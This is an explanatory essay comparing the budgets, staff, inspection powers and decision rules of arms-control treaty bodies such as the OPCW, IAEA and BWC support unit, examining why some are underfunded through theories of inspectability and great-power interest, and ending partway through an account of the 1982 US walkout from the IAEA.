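# Why treaty bodies that govern dangerous technologies are often underfunded, and what this means for an international AI body

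## The treaty bodies compared by budget, staff and powers

A treaty body is an organisation or office that states set up to help carry out a treaty. The bodies that deal with dangerous technologies differ enormously in size. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or keep biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, does the same for chemical weapons. Nearly every state belongs to both. The CWC's treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, has its own inspectors and a 2026 budget of EUR 82.9 million. The BWC has a support unit in a United Nations office in Geneva, with four core posts and no right to carry out inspections.

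The BWC has 189 member states according to its Implementation Support Unit (2025), and 190 according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. The unit has four staff, up from three before 2022. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request. Inspections are routine under the CWC. The OPCW (2025) budget decision for 2026 provides for 210 inspections that year under the article that covers the chemical industry, and 241 in 2027.

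### How a treaty body is governed and paid for

The members of a large treaty body meet as a full assembly, usually once a year, to take the main decisions, above all on the budget. A smaller council of member states meets more often and prepares those decisions. The secretariat, which sits below the council, is the permanent staff, who work for the organisation and not for any one government. For the OPCW's 2026 budget, the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, prepared a draft. The Executive Council considered it and sent it on to the Conference of the States Parties, which adopted it on 25 November 2025.

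The BWC has no council and almost no secretariat. Its members hold a three-day meeting each year, where they manage the budget, and a Review Conference about every five years. The support unit has no permanent legal basis. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a civil-society network, the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, reminded delegates in December 2023 that it continues only if each Review Conference renews it (BWPP, *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements*, 2023). Many delegations supported the unit that day, and some wanted to make it permanent.

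The OPCW's members try for agreement but can vote if they fail. BWC members decide only by consensus, when nobody objects, so a single state can block a decision about money or inspections. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members failed to agree even on a programme of work or on rules of procedure at their December 2025 meeting. A working group on strengthening the convention has the same problem. By the second day of its August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed 90.6 per cent of a draft report, but none of it binds anyone until they agree to the whole. Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The chair had to set aside some subjects as too divisive, including the role of consensus.

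Most of the money comes through a regular budget, which all members approve and must fund through assessed contributions. The OPCW sets these contributions using the United Nations scale of assessments, which is based mainly on national income, and adjusts them because its membership differs slightly from the UN's (OPCW draft decision, 2025). The BWC does the same. On the UN scale, the largest payer owes 22 per cent and the smallest 0.001 per cent. Without the adjustment, those shares would be EUR 17.6 million and EUR 800 of the EUR 80.0 million that the OPCW is collecting for 2026, and about USD 470,000 and USD 21 of the BWC's 2023 costs.

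The BWC's support unit sits in a UN office, but the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Financial Matters* states that the BWC, the mine-ban convention and two other arms treaties receive nothing from the UN regular budget.

Treaty bodies also receive voluntary contributions, which donors often tie to a purpose. For example, the European Union funded a 2024 workshop in Qatar for the officials who handle the BWC in Middle Eastern and North African governments. Voluntary contributions cover all the costs of the unit that serves the mine-ban convention, including salaries. Because members pay at different times of year, or not at all, many bodies keep a cash reserve, called a working capital fund, to cover shortfalls.

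### Seven bodies side by side

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna is the largest body in the comparison. Its safeguards check that nuclear material is not going into weapons, and it also promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions with a worldwide network of sensors, although its treaty has never entered into force. The Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports of conventional weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

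| Body | Members | Yearly budget | Staff | Inspection rights | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 180 | EUR 442.1 million regular; EUR 758.9 million in all (2026) | about 2,500 | Routine, short-notice and special inspections under safeguards agreements | Two-thirds vote on the budget; consensus by custom |
| CTBTO | 187 signatories | USD 125.9 million (2022) | about 300 | On-site inspections only once the treaty is in force; sensors meanwhile | Consensus sought, then two-thirds vote |
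| OPCW | 193 | EUR 82.9 million (2026) | about 500 | Routine inspections; challenge inspections at short notice | Consensus sought, then two-thirds vote |
| Ozone treaty secretariat | 198 | about USD 6 million | about 20 | None; members report their own data | Consensus sought, then two-thirds vote |
| BWC support unit | 189 | USD 2.1 million, with meetings (2023) | 4 core posts | None | Consensus |
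| Arms Trade Treaty secretariat | over 110 | about USD 1 million | a handful | None; members report their own transfers | Consensus sought, then two-thirds vote |
| Mine-ban support unit | about 160 | CHF 0.78 million, without meetings (2025) | 3.6 full-time posts | None; members can vote to send a fact-finding mission | Consensus in practice |

The IAEA figures come from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). The financial figures for the test-ban organisation and the BWC come from *Verifying the BWC* (2023) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The mine-ban figures come from the *Financial Update* (2025) by the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit. Entries marked "about" are round numbers that indicate little more than the order of magnitude.

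The BWC budget includes the cost of members' meetings and the mine-ban budget does not, so the two offices are closer in size than their budgets suggest. The ozone secretariat's budget of a few million dollars excludes a separate fund, worth USD 965 million for 2024–2026, that pays developing countries to give up the banned chemicals. The BWC unit's four posts are a minimum, since five of its officers, not counting an intern, served at the December 2025 meeting, and donors presumably paid for the fifth.

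The IAEA's EUR 758.9 million needs the most careful reading because it is planned spending, not all of which was funded when the agency published the figure. It combines the regular budget with EUR 129.1 million for technical cooperation (help with cancer treatment or farming, for example) and EUR 187.6 million, about a quarter of the total, for activities that still needed donors.

The IAEA and the OPCW each allot about two fifths of their regular budget to verification. The IAEA's 2026 budget includes EUR 171.4 million for nuclear verification, and the OPCW allots EUR 33.2 million to verifying the chemical weapons ban. The rest goes to other work such as assistance, administration and safety. People who propose "an IAEA" for another technology usually have the inspectorate in mind, but that is less than half of what members pay for.

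The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not in the table because it has no secretariat of its own. The IAEA checks compliance under a separate safeguards agreement with each member that has no nuclear weapons. The treaty's members share the cost of their review meetings, but some dues had been outstanding since 1995, according to a United Nations (2024) financial report. A treaty can thus have strong verification without its own office if another organisation does the work.

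Dividing the regular budget by the number of members gives an average cost per state:

- IAEA: EUR 442.1 million ÷ 180 ≈ EUR 2.46 million
- OPCW: EUR 82.9 million ÷ 193 ≈ EUR 430,000
- BWC: USD 2.14 million ÷ 189 ≈ USD 11,300

The average member therefore pays more than two hundred times as much toward the IAEA as toward the BWC. No state pays exactly the average, since rich states contribute most of the money. But the two memberships overlap so heavily that the gap largely reflects the same governments paying very different amounts for different treaties, so a shortage of money in national treasuries cannot explain it.

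### Four meanings of "underfunded"

Writers often call these bodies underfunded, but they do not all mean the same thing. A budget may be small in absolute terms, or too small for the staff to do what the members have told them to do. It may be too small for the hazard, even if the staff carry out every task they have. Or it may be adequate on paper, but the body runs short of cash during the year because members pay late.

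The mine-ban unit is tiny, but it is hard to call it small for its mandate. It spent CHF 758,348 in 2024 against a planned CHF 769,810, so it did roughly what its members had asked for. Its income was less secure. Twenty-four states gave a total of CHF 546,164, and the unit covered the gap of about CHF 212,000 with money left over from 2023. In June 2025 its director warned that there would be no leftover money to draw on that year. The unit does, however, hold a reserve of about one year's spending, which is far larger relative to spending than the reserves of most larger bodies.

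The IAEA has the most money of any body in the table, but it is arguably underfunded for its mandate. Excluding technical cooperation, it lists about 30 per cent of its planned activities for 2026 as unfunded. Its members held the regular budget at the 2025 figure, with no allowance for inflation, while the agency was applying safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material. The 30 per cent figure should be discounted somewhat, because the agency wrote the list itself and has good reason to make it long. But its members assigned it the growing workload without raising the budget to match.

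The BWC unit is small, but it may not be too small for its modest mandate. It prepares meetings, helps governments apply the convention, runs a database of offers and requests for assistance, and collects members' yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. Four people can more or less manage that. Critics' real complaint is that the unit is small for the hazard, and proposals for a larger body show what a different institution might cost. In the 1990s, negotiators envisaged an organisation of around 250 people that would make about 100 visits and inspections a year for USD 30 million, which UNIDIR converts to USD 53 million in 2023 money. CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024) reports that in December 2024 the United States proposed a lean organisation at about half the cost of the OPCW, or some EUR 41 million. Either would cost around twenty times what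 the BWC costs now, or more. These figures are prices for particular designs, and how much spending the danger from biological weapons would justify remains a judgement about risk, on which people can disagree even if they accept every figure in the table.

Even with an approved budget, a treaty body can run short of cash when members pay late. The OPCW had been losing purchasing power to inflation for more than a decade when its members agreed a significant budget increase for 2024–2025, which put it on a "more viable financial footing", according to an OPCW (2025) report. But 32 members were in arrears in November 2025, and the budget decision notes the organisation's reliance on its working capital fund to cover the shortfalls. The target for that fund is EUR 8–9 million, little more than a month's spending. The test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, also receives contributions late. Its *Status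 of Assessed Contributions* (2026) does not list China, whose share of the UN scale of assessments is about a fifth, among the states that had paid in full by 9 August 2026.

Late payments can threaten a small office's survival. In March 2017 Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the three governments that act as the BWC's depositaries, wrote to the other members that the money in hand would cover the support unit's contracts only until the end of April (Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017)). The whole budget that year was about USD 1.1 million, according to figures in BWPP (2017), an amount that any of a few dozen governments could easily have covered. Members set up a working capital fund the following year, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes that the fund hold a full year's costs, though contributions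 would stay voluntary.

### The McDonald's comparison

The best-known remark about the BWC's budget comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that the convention had USD 1.4 million a year, less than an average McDonald's restaurant. His endnote cites Feakes, the head of the support unit, for the budget and McDonald's company accounts for the restaurant figure, about USD 2.8 million a year in expenses. That figure covers only the restaurants that the company runs itself. Franchisees run the great majority, and the accounts do not give their costs.

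Ord's comparison of the BWC's budget with the cost of running a McDonald's restaurant still holds. The convention cost USD 2.14 million in 2023. In 2024, McDonald's reported expenses of about USD 8.3 billion at the roughly 2,100 restaurants it ran, or about USD 4 million each. The BWC therefore costs slightly more than half as much as a restaurant, compared with half at the time of Ord's figure. Its budget has grown by about 50 per cent since then, and a restaurant's expenses have grown by almost as much.

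The restaurant comparison is a fair and memorable measure of the BWC budget's absolute size, but it doesn't help with the other three meanings of "underfunded". By the same measure, the mine-ban unit's budget is about a quarter of a restaurant's, and few people think that a scandal. The OPCW, which sends inspectors all over the world, has the budget of more than twenty restaurants, which is still a trivial sum for 193 governments. The BWC figure is alarming because of the belief that biological weapons are dangerous enough to need much more than a meetings office, and that belief has to be justified separately.

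### Five explanations of the difference

There are five main explanations for why some of these bodies have hundreds of inspectors and others a handful of staff. The technical explanation is that a body grows when inspectors can find and measure the hazard, as they can with uranium but not with microbes. A second is that powerful states pay for the inspections that serve their own security and neglect the rest. Lawyers tend to point to the founding treaty, because members must fund an organisation with inspectors if they have agreed to one, and can otherwise go for decades without it. Others blame the way members pay, with frozen budgets, late dues and gifts tied to the donor's purposes. Finally, some of these bodies may be small because the job is small, so that a few capable people are enough and more money would achieve little.

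## The view that a body grows where the hazard can be inspected

The technical explanation is that governments pay for inspectors when inspections can reveal cheating without revealing much else. Nuclear material can be inspected this way because a state that wants a bomb needs large, costly plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and inspectors who weigh and sample the material there learn little about the rest of the country's defences. Biological work is harder to inspect. The same fermenter can serve a vaccine maker or a weapons programme, a small culture multiplies in days, and companies guard their laboratory work. If this explanation is right, the OPCW has about 500 staff and the BWC four because chemistry is easier to inspect than biology, and campaigning for a bigger BWC budget will achieve little until someone works out how to inspect a laboratory.

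### Why a state with nothing to hide might refuse inspectors

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) give the most exact version of the argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that arms limits are rare because states refuse to give inspectors the access needed to rule out cheating. Someone who searches a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Without this problem, rivals should prefer a limit to an arms race, since it would leave them equally safe for less money. Limits are usually said to be rare because each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is not enough, because a state could end the fear by admitting inspectors wherever its rival wanted to send them.

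Their model has two states, one that might build a new weapon and one that watches it. In each period an attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and the watching state detects it with probability τ. *S* is what a deal saves the two states between them. *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than if its rival caught and punished it. Leaving out the discount on future periods, a deal deters cheating when

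[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The right side is what a state can expect to gain by cheating, and the left side is what it can expect to lose. It loses the benefits of the deal if the attempt succeeds and the weapon becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the other state notices.

More dangerous weapons need closer inspection. In an example with invented numbers, λ is 0.1, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. Monitoring then has to detect about 22 per cent of unsuccessful attempts if the weapon is worth 40 to the cheat, and about 67 per cent if it is worth 80.

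But closer inspection also improves the inspecting state's chances in a war. Beyond some level of openness, that state would gain more by attacking with what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state refuses to open up that far. If the most it can safely accept is monitoring that detects half of all attempts, the two states can agree to ban the weapon worth 40 but not the one worth 80, even though both states would gain from banning that one too.

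Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq in the 1990s, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. He had good reason to fear inspectors, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

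The same problem shaped arms talks between the world wars. Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, and those treaties needed no inspectors because battleships take years to build in open yards where spies can see them.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure does not show how often the fear of exposure was decisive in failed negotiations, since other obstacles were present in all of them.

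Coe and Vaynman also treat inspection as free in their model. They argue that inspectors usually cost next to nothing compared with weapons or war, and they suspect that the expense has rarely prevented a deal. The IAEA's regular budget, for example, is about 0.02 per cent of the USD 2.7 trillion that, by their figures, the world spent on its militaries in 2016. On this account, the hard part is getting states to accept inspectors, and paying for them is a minor matter once states have agreed.

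An international body can make inspections easier to accept. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one rival inspects the other, but they note that a third party could instead see everything and report only whether the state was complying. They add that this works only if both sides trust the third party to be impartial and to keep out spies. The UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to keep spies out.

### Telling a weapons programme from a factory

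Vaynman's later paper with Volpe, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examines which technologies make the problem worst. It rates 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, on two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether weapons and civilian products come off the same production lines, how armed forces deploy the weapon, and how fast a state could convert one use to the other. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology will see much that has nothing to do with the treaty.

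Low distinguishability means that a treaty needs close inspection, and high integration makes such inspection risky. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination a "dead zone", where they expect negotiations to fail. They place drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953 in this zone. The only exception they find is the BWC, which has no inspectors.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | What states agreed |
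|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | With difficulty: the same plants make reactor fuel and bomb material | Narrowly, for deterrence and electricity | A ban for most states, with routine inspections |
| Chemical | With difficulty | Narrowly in armed forces, very widely in industry | A full ban, with routine inspections and protection for trade secrets |
| Biological, before 1953 | With difficulty | Narrowly | A ban on use in war only (1925) |
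| Biological, since 1953 | With difficulty: some of the agents are microscopic and have peaceful uses | Widely | A full ban, without inspections |

The nuclear case fits this view best. American officials in the 1950s and 1960s knew that a civilian programme would bring a country most of the way to a bomb. One of them wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often locate a nuclear plant but usually needed an inspection to tell what went on inside it. Inspection was tolerable because nuclear plants are separate from other facilities. West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear ones. In Vaynman and Volpe's account of the talks, the West Germans raised no fear for their other defences, and they saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that they were not building a bomb.

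Even in the nuclear field, states accept inspection much more readily at some stages of the work than at others. Coe and Vaynman write that a state produces bomb material slowly in a few large plants, but could assemble a weapon quickly at many military bases and pass the work off as ordinary explosives testing. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reflected this difference, providing for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

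Chemistry and biology are harder to separate, which is a problem because the gap between the OPCW and the BWC is the one that most needs explaining. Vaynman and Volpe say that specialised military units handle both kinds of weapon, and that both kinds of industry are present throughout the economy. That description suggests the two technologies are similar. Yet Vaynman and Volpe class chemical technology as niche, because its military use is limited, and modern biotechnology as integrated.

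The quantity of material involved probably explains more. Coe and Vaynman point out that a weapon needs more intrusive inspection if it is small and if a state can make it quickly in many places. A chemical arsenal runs to hundreds or thousands of tonnes, and making it takes large amounts of specific ingredients, which companies buy, store and record. An inspector can look for missing tonnes at a chemical plant but has no equivalent check in a microbiology laboratory, because a biological arsenal can start from a vial.

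When a weapon is very easy to recognise, states can check on one another with spies and satellites and need no inspectorate. Vaynman and Volpe count eight easily recognised technologies, among them warships and machine guns, that states limited without any cooperative monitoring. So a treaty body does not simply grow as its hazard becomes easier to observe. Large inspectorates appear where outsiders cannot see enough from a distance but can see enough on site.

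### How the OPCW inspects chemicals

The OPCW is the main evidence for the technical view, because it carries out inspections in a huge private industry that makes thousands of legitimate products. It can do so because the CWC treats chemicals differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) explains that the convention sorts the dangerous ones into three lists, or schedules, by their relevance to weapons and the extent of their legitimate uses.

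Schedule 1 lists chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. A member may keep no more than a tonne of these chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 lists chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

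Each member then declares any weapons, any plants that once made them, and industrial sites that handle more than a set amount of the listed chemicals. Members must declare a site that makes over 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, and inspectors may visit if the total is above 200 tonnes. The system also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of them could switch to making weapons. Everything else depends on these declarations, and some arrive late. In 2023, 68 members sent their yearly industry declarations on time, against a target of 76, according to the OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025). The organisation stopped using that target the following year.

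Inspectors watch weapons stockpiles most closely. They compare the stocks with the declaration, then monitor the destruction on site, both in person and with instruments. The state that owns the stockpile pays for this. The American bill was EUR 3.5 million in the 2018 financial year, on top of an ordinary contribution of EUR 14.4 million. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, and destruction finished in July 2023, when the United States disposed of its last rockets in Kentucky. That total covers only what governments declared. In 2026 inspectors found munitions in Syria that the country had never reported, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

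Industry inspections are lighter. At a Schedule 3 plant, the team gives five days' notice, stays for no more than 24 hours and checks that the plant's activities match the declaration. It can inspect the same site at most twice a year. A determined cheat could probably remove the evidence in five days, or do the work at an undeclared site.

The negotiators meant challenge inspections to deal with that. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote to within 12 hours. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Perhaps the threat alone deters cheating, but governments also have reason to hold back. A request is an accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can say that the OPCW has cleared it. In practice, therefore,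 routine visits keep the inspectors employed.

Most of those visits are now to industrial sites. Inspections of stockpiles and former weapons plants fell from 52 in 2023 to 29 in 2024, while 210 industry inspections are planned for 2026. The OPCW expects to recover less than EUR 250,000 in 2026 from the states whose weapons and former weapons plants it inspects, a small fraction of what the United States alone once owed.

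This change is a useful test. If members had been paying for inspectors only to watch the destruction of stockpiles, the budget should have fallen steeply after 2023. It was EUR 71.7 million in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, and EUR 82.9 million in 2026. That 16 per cent increase was probably smaller than inflation, so the organisation has become slightly poorer, but members have not dismantled it. This is consistent with what the technical view predicts, since there are still thousands of plants worth inspecting. However, organisations also tend to outlive their original tasks for reasons unrelated to technology, so the evidence is only moderately strong.

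### How chemical companies came to accept inspectors

In 1984 the United States proposed a chemical weapons treaty with short-notice inspections that became known as "anytime, anywhere". Chemical companies feared for their trade secrets and, as Vaynman and Volpe note, pressed for limits on what inspectors could do.

From the late 1980s, governments tested the idea by sending mock inspection teams into working chemical plants in their own countries, and negotiators in Geneva compared the results. The trials turned a general fear of espionage into a list of practical problems that negotiators could write rules for, such as where to analyse samples and which records an inspector could take away.

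Britain ran practice challenge inspections at its own military sites, and its officials developed an approach called managed access. The host has to let inspectors in, but it can cover sensitive equipment, put papers away and log off computers. It can also insist that inspectors test samples only for whether listed chemicals are present, so the analysis does not reveal a secret recipe. The United States dropped its "anytime, anywhere" demand in 1991, and managed access became part of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

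By the time the US Senate voted on the convention in 1997, the main association of US chemical manufacturers was campaigning for it. The trials were part of the reason, since the companies had helped shape the rules and knew what an inspection would involve. They also stood to lose money if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association warned that this could mean hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost exports.

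### How far states can make a technology inspectable

The history of the chemical talks also provides the main objection to the technical view. Chemistry changed little between 1984 and the end of the negotiations in 1992, but people changed the method of inspection through research, rehearsal and bargaining. If a technology can be made easier to inspect, the nature of the technology is a poor excuse for a small treaty body, which may be small because governments never tried to do so.

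Coe and Vaynman's own evidence includes another example, the talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning intermediate-range missiles, which failed to produce an agreement from 1980 to 1983. The Americans demanded access to almost any missile site, then realised that they could not give Soviet inspectors the same access. In the talks of 1985–1987 they proposed access to a single production plant, and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' secrecy served more to hide incompetence than to protect the country. The two governments signed a treaty in 1987, although the missiles had changed little.

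A defender of the technical view can reply that even ingenious inspection methods need something they can detect. The sensor was possible because a missile is a large object that has to leave the factory through a gate. Managed access works because a chemist can test for one molecule and ignore the rest. In biology, a violation often depends on what scientists intend to do with an organism they may lawfully possess, and no instrument measures intent. On this view, research can improve inspection in every field but will get much further in some than in others. Vaynman and Volpe take roughly this position, arguing that technology narrows negotiators' options but does not determine the result.

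The reply is persuasive for nuclear and chemical weapons but unproven for biological ones. Negotiations on a BWC inspection system collapsed in 2001, so nobody knows how well one would have worked after a decade of practice. The reasoning may also be circular, because Coe and Vaynman judge how dangerous inspection was to a state largely by what its officials believed at the time, and in the missile talks those beliefs softened just before the deal. Officials who want an agreement for other reasons may well convince themselves that the risks are acceptable. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), a summary of her book, upheavals such as a change of leader can make arms control between adversaries possible.

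An inspectable hazard also does not guarantee that the money arrives. The OPCW ran short in 2026, although chemical plants were as easy to inspect as they had been the year before. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution, and that the Director-General told staff operational activities would pause in December.

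## The view that powerful states fund what serves them

The OPCW's cash crisis of 2026 began in Washington, which points to a more political explanation of why treaty bodies differ. On this view, each body is about as strong as its largest members want it to be. These members pay for inspectors to watch the countries that worry them, but become less enthusiastic when the inspectors might inspect them or reach an inconvenient conclusion. They can act on these preferences because they supply much of the money. The United States and China together are responsible for 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget, and both pay late (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*).

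Political scientists explain this view in terms of delegation. Governments give a job to an agent, here the treaty body, when it can do the job more cheaply or more credibly than they can. If each of 180 states had to check every other, they would need more than 16,000 bilateral arrangements, and few would trust a rival's findings, so a single inspectorate does the checking for all of them. But the agent may start to pursue its own aims or serve someone else's. Governments therefore choose its head, limit its money and keep the gravest decisions for themselves. The theory predicts a strong body where inspection saves the main funders trouble and is unlikely to be used against them, and a weak one elsewhere.

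### The IAEA's slow start

The first plan for international control of nuclear energy would have bound the strongest states, and it failed. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations, wanted to bar states from using the veto to protect violators from punishment. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and would not surrender its veto.

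In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower asked much less of the great powers. They would donate some nuclear material to an agency, which would pass it on to other countries for peaceful use, and nobody would have to disarm. In October 1956, 81 nations unanimously approved the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, which came into force the next year. Fischer, who helped to negotiate the Statute and then spent more than two decades on the agency's staff, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that by 1958 politics had changed so much that the agency could not begin some of its main tasks.

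The United States preferred to supply reactors and fuel directly to friendly countries and to check on them itself, and the Soviet Union opposed safeguards in the IAEA's early years. The IAEA hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's review of historian Elisabeth Roehrlich's book *Inspectors for Peace*. The early safeguards mostly covered single plants or deliveries of fuel, so a country could accept inspectors at one reactor and build another without them.

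The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers closer on nuclear arms control. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China followed in 1964, and neither superpower wanted more countries to have one. The United States began transferring its own inspection arrangements to the IAEA, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, which gave the agency most of the inspection work it has today.

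This is the best evidence for the political view, because inspectors could have weighed uranium about as well in 1958 as in 1968, but the two superpowers' interests had changed. The agency also grew partly because there was much more to inspect, as nuclear power became a commercial technology in the same years and the oil crisis of 1973 made it more attractive.

Fischer also noticed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance in normal times and gave it more to do when something went wrong, as they did after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. That fits an explanation based on interests, but it means that governments can go years without acting on those interests until a shock prompts them to.

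### Inspection in return for technology

Agreement between the superpowers was not enough to make other states willing to join. Many developing countries suspected that safeguards were a way for the great powers to ration nuclear technology. To address this, the Statute and later the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology to states that accepted inspection.

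The help rarely involves power stations. Fischer describes a stream of small projects using radioisotopes and radiation, which changes in international politics seldom disrupted. A country with no reactor, and no worry about a neighbour's, still gains a cancer clinic or a laboratory from the IAEA, which gives its diplomats a reason to defend the agency's budget. About 70 per cent of the agency's activities in 1982 were for purposes other than safeguards, according to the US State Department's *IG on IAEA Reassessment* (1982), the notes of a meeting of American officials.

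The bargain also limits what the largest payer can demand. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, repeated a finding that neither the State Department nor the IAEA tried systematically to withhold this aid from Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all of which the United States then listed as sponsors of terrorism. They also did not withhold it from India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that wanted only inspections would probably not have designed such a programme, but it could tolerate one in order to get the inspections accepted.

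The OPCW made a similar deal but offered less. Its first Director-General, José Bustani, told members in 2002 that most developing countries had little understanding of chemical weapons when they joined and were attracted by technology and technical assistance. Yet cooperation and assistance took only 6 per cent of the budget, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002). Technical cooperation accounts for 17 per cent of the IAEA's planned spending in 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they may help explain why fewer governments would feel a direct loss if the OPCW shrank than if the IAEA did.

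### How large members get their way

No state has a veto in the IAEA or the OPCW, so powerful members need other means of influence, some of which are written into the rules. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors, 13 go to states with advanced nuclear technology, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The Board chooses the Director General by a two-thirds majority, so those 13 states could block any candidate if they voted together. They include rivals such as the United States, Russia and China, and seldom vote together. But the rules still guarantee the strongest states seats on the Board. Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, calls eligibility for these seats "artfully defined".

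States can also influence the agency by supplying what it lacks. It has no spies, so it examines intelligence from members, including Israeli information about past nuclear work in Iran. In the early 1980s, American national laboratories such as Los Alamos did much of the research behind its safeguards. When the agency planned stronger safeguards in the 1990s, the GAO expected it to turn mainly to American voluntary contributions if the savings it hoped for did not appear. Donors do not need to give the inspectors orders, because their support determines which activities are easy to carry out.

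Large members can also influence other governments. India had usually been lenient towards Iran on the IAEA Board, but in 2005 it voted against Iran while negotiating a nuclear agreement with the United States that it badly wanted. Findlay notes that Indian analysts widely connected the vote to the negotiations.

The bluntest way for a powerful state to put pressure on a treaty body is to threaten to leave or to stop paying. The United States has publicly done both at the two largest inspectorates, with different results.

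### The American walkout of 1982

In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor near Baghdad. The IAEA's members responded that year by suspending technical assistance to Israel, and at the General Conference in September 1982 several wanted to go further. The massacre of Palestinians in Beirut's refugee camps a few days earlier had added to the anger.

On the last morning of the conference, a proposal to suspend Israel's rights as a member failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed. In the afternoon Iraq proposed instead that the conference reject the Israeli delegates' credentials, which required only a simple majority. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) lists 40 votes for, 40 against and six abstentions, and the president declared the proposal lost. Then the delegate of Madagascar said that he had been present and wanted his "yes"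 recorded. The agency's legal director advised that it should count, and the president agreed. The Americans appealed against the ruling and lost by 40 votes to 37. Iraq's proposal passed, 41 to 40.

The British, American and Italian delegations walked out. Israel suffered almost no practical harm, since the conference had about an hour left and Israel remained a member of the agency, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency*. But American officials saw the start of a campaign to drive Israel out of the whole UN system, so they suspended payments, stayed away from IAEA meetings and announced a review of US membership. In October they made a similar threat to the International Telecommunication Union, whose members then rejected a proposal to suspend Israel, according to JTA's *State Department Pleased That Itu Rejected Move to Suspend Israel*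 (1982).

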